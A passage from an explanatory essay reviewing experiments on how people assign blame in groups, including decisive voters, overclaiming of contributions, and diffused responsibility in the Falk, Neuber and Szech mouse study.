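| equal, unequal, unequal | 3 | 0.11 | 1.83 | 2.33 | 4.27 |
| unequal, equal, equal | none | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.51 |
| equal, unequal, equal | none | 0.17 | 1.43 | 0.08 | 1.68 |
| equal, equal, unequal | none | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| equal, equal, equal | none | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Non-voters took an average of 2.12 points from the decisive voter, whose vote completed the majority for the unequal division. They took an average of 1.72 points from others who chose that division while the result was still open. The strict-causation measure would blame only the decisive voter, because her vote made the outcome certain. The non-voters punished her more, but they also punished the others who supported the unequal division.

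Even this difference was clear only when the decisive voter voted last. When the first two voters both chose the unequal division, the difference between their punishments was not statistically significant.

Later results cast doubt on the finding that people especially blame the decisive voter. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making* could not replicate it, and found that punishment depended on how unkind a vote was. In *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, Caputo and Duch (2024) let one member choose which of three divisions the group would vote on, and also found weaker support for special blame of the decisive voter.

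The bottom half of the table shows that the first voter still lost 1.33 points when she chose the unequal division and the other two outvoted her, even though the non-voters received their full 5. She lost 1.68 when the third voter supported her. So most of her punishment did not depend on the harm occurring, which fits Heitzig and Hiller's view that luck is no excuse better than it fits any theory that blames people only for harm they helped to cause.

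But people also punished votes that could not have done any harm. A third voter who chose the unequal division after two votes against it lost 0.92 points, although she could see that the vote was already decided and so was not risking any harm. When she made the same choice after two votes in favour, she lost 0.86 points. Under the NESS test, her vote could count as a cause in the second case but not in the first. Since the punishments were almost the same, the non-voters seem to have punished her partly for what she wanted.

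The total punishment also looks fixed. Whenever the unequal division won, the voters together lost between 4.0 and 4.3 points, whether two or three of them had supported it. When the third voter joined the first two, voter 1's punishment fell from 1.86 to 1.50 points, as expected if the voters share one amount of blame. But the experiment allowed only seven points of punishment in total, so someone who wanted to use all seven could punish a third voter only by taking fewer points from the others. Testing whether people blame the first voter less would require a separate limit for each voter.

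### Shares that add up to more than the whole

When members of a group estimate their own contributions, the totals often exceed 100%. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work*, attribute this partly to people thinking more about their own work than about other people's. They predicted that larger groups would overclaim more because there are more contributions to overlook, and they reported this result in the paper's title. According to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40*, students' claims added up to more than 140% in some teams of eight or more.

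The students' overclaiming is weak evidence for subadditive measures, on which the members' scores can add up to more than the group's, because no single student thought that the total was above 100%. Each made a claim about their own part, and the claims could not all be true. Overclaiming also fell when students first estimated how much the others had done, which suggests that it is a mistake people correct once they notice it. The ratings of club members are slightly better evidence, because the same observer often gave several voters more than half of the highest possible rating. But an observer who moves a separate slider for each person may not be thinking of a total.

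*How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* finds that, in groups of three, people hold a member who receives the outcome of a group decision more responsible than members who contributed just as much but did not receive it. People also assign more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. The Shapley value would give all three members equal shares, because it depends only on what each contributed.

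Participants rated only individuals, so none of this shows how people compare a group's blame with that of its members. *The Group Knobe Effect* examines whether people think of groups as agents in their own right. The Knobe effect is people's tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional more often than a helpful one. The study finds that people blame groups as such, and do not just use the group's name as shorthand for its members. This makes blaming an organisation less foreign to ordinary thinking than critics might suppose, but it does not show that an organisation can deserve blame. To test subadditivity, an experimenter would have to ask the same people to rate the blame of each member, several smaller groups and the whole group on one scale.

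### How people act when they share responsibility

People also feel less responsible themselves when others decide with them. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, 40 participants rated their own responsibility after deciding alone, in a pair or in a larger group. The average rating, standardized within each participant, fell by 0.76 standard deviations from alone to a pair and by another 0.24 from a pair to a group. Ratings were lower still when participants had no choice.

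*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested whether sharing a decision also changes what people do. Some participants decided alone whether to accept money in return for the death of a mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one member agreed. Participants in groups were significantly more likely to agree than those who decided alone.

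These participants were in the same position as the soldiers in the firing squad, since one act was enough to do all the harm. An earlier version of the study, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (2013), found that people were more likely to agree to the killing the less they thought their own choice would affect the outcome, and that many more mice died in the group condition. Part of that increase follows simply from the rule that one person's agreement killed all eight mice. If each person had a 20% chance of agreeing in both conditions, a mouse would die 20% of the time when people decided alone, but all eight would die 83% of the time in the groups, because 1 − 0.8⁸ is about 0.83.

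The higher rate of agreement does not prove that participants thought they were less to blame, because someone who cared only about the number of mice, and expected many others to agree, would also have had less reason to refuse in a group. Refusing in a group saves all eight mice if the other seven people refuse, and none otherwise. If each of the others agrees with a probability of 20%, refusing saves 8 × 0.8⁷, or about 1.7 mice on average, more than the one mouse that someone deciding alone can save. Above a probability of about 26%, it saves less than one. Heitzig and Hiller would not accept expecting others to agree as an excuse, but the experiment suggests that this expectation affects what people do.

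In the voting experiment, some people avoided casting the decisive vote. Of the voters who chose the unequal division when their own vote would decide the outcome, about a fifth strategically voted against it when they could leave the decision to a later voter. The punishments gave them a good reason to do this. If the unequal division won, a voter who had opposed it got the same 9 points as the others and lost an average of only 0.15 to punishment, compared with 2.12 for the decisive voter. The risk was that later voters would choose the equal division, which would give the strategic voter only 5 points.
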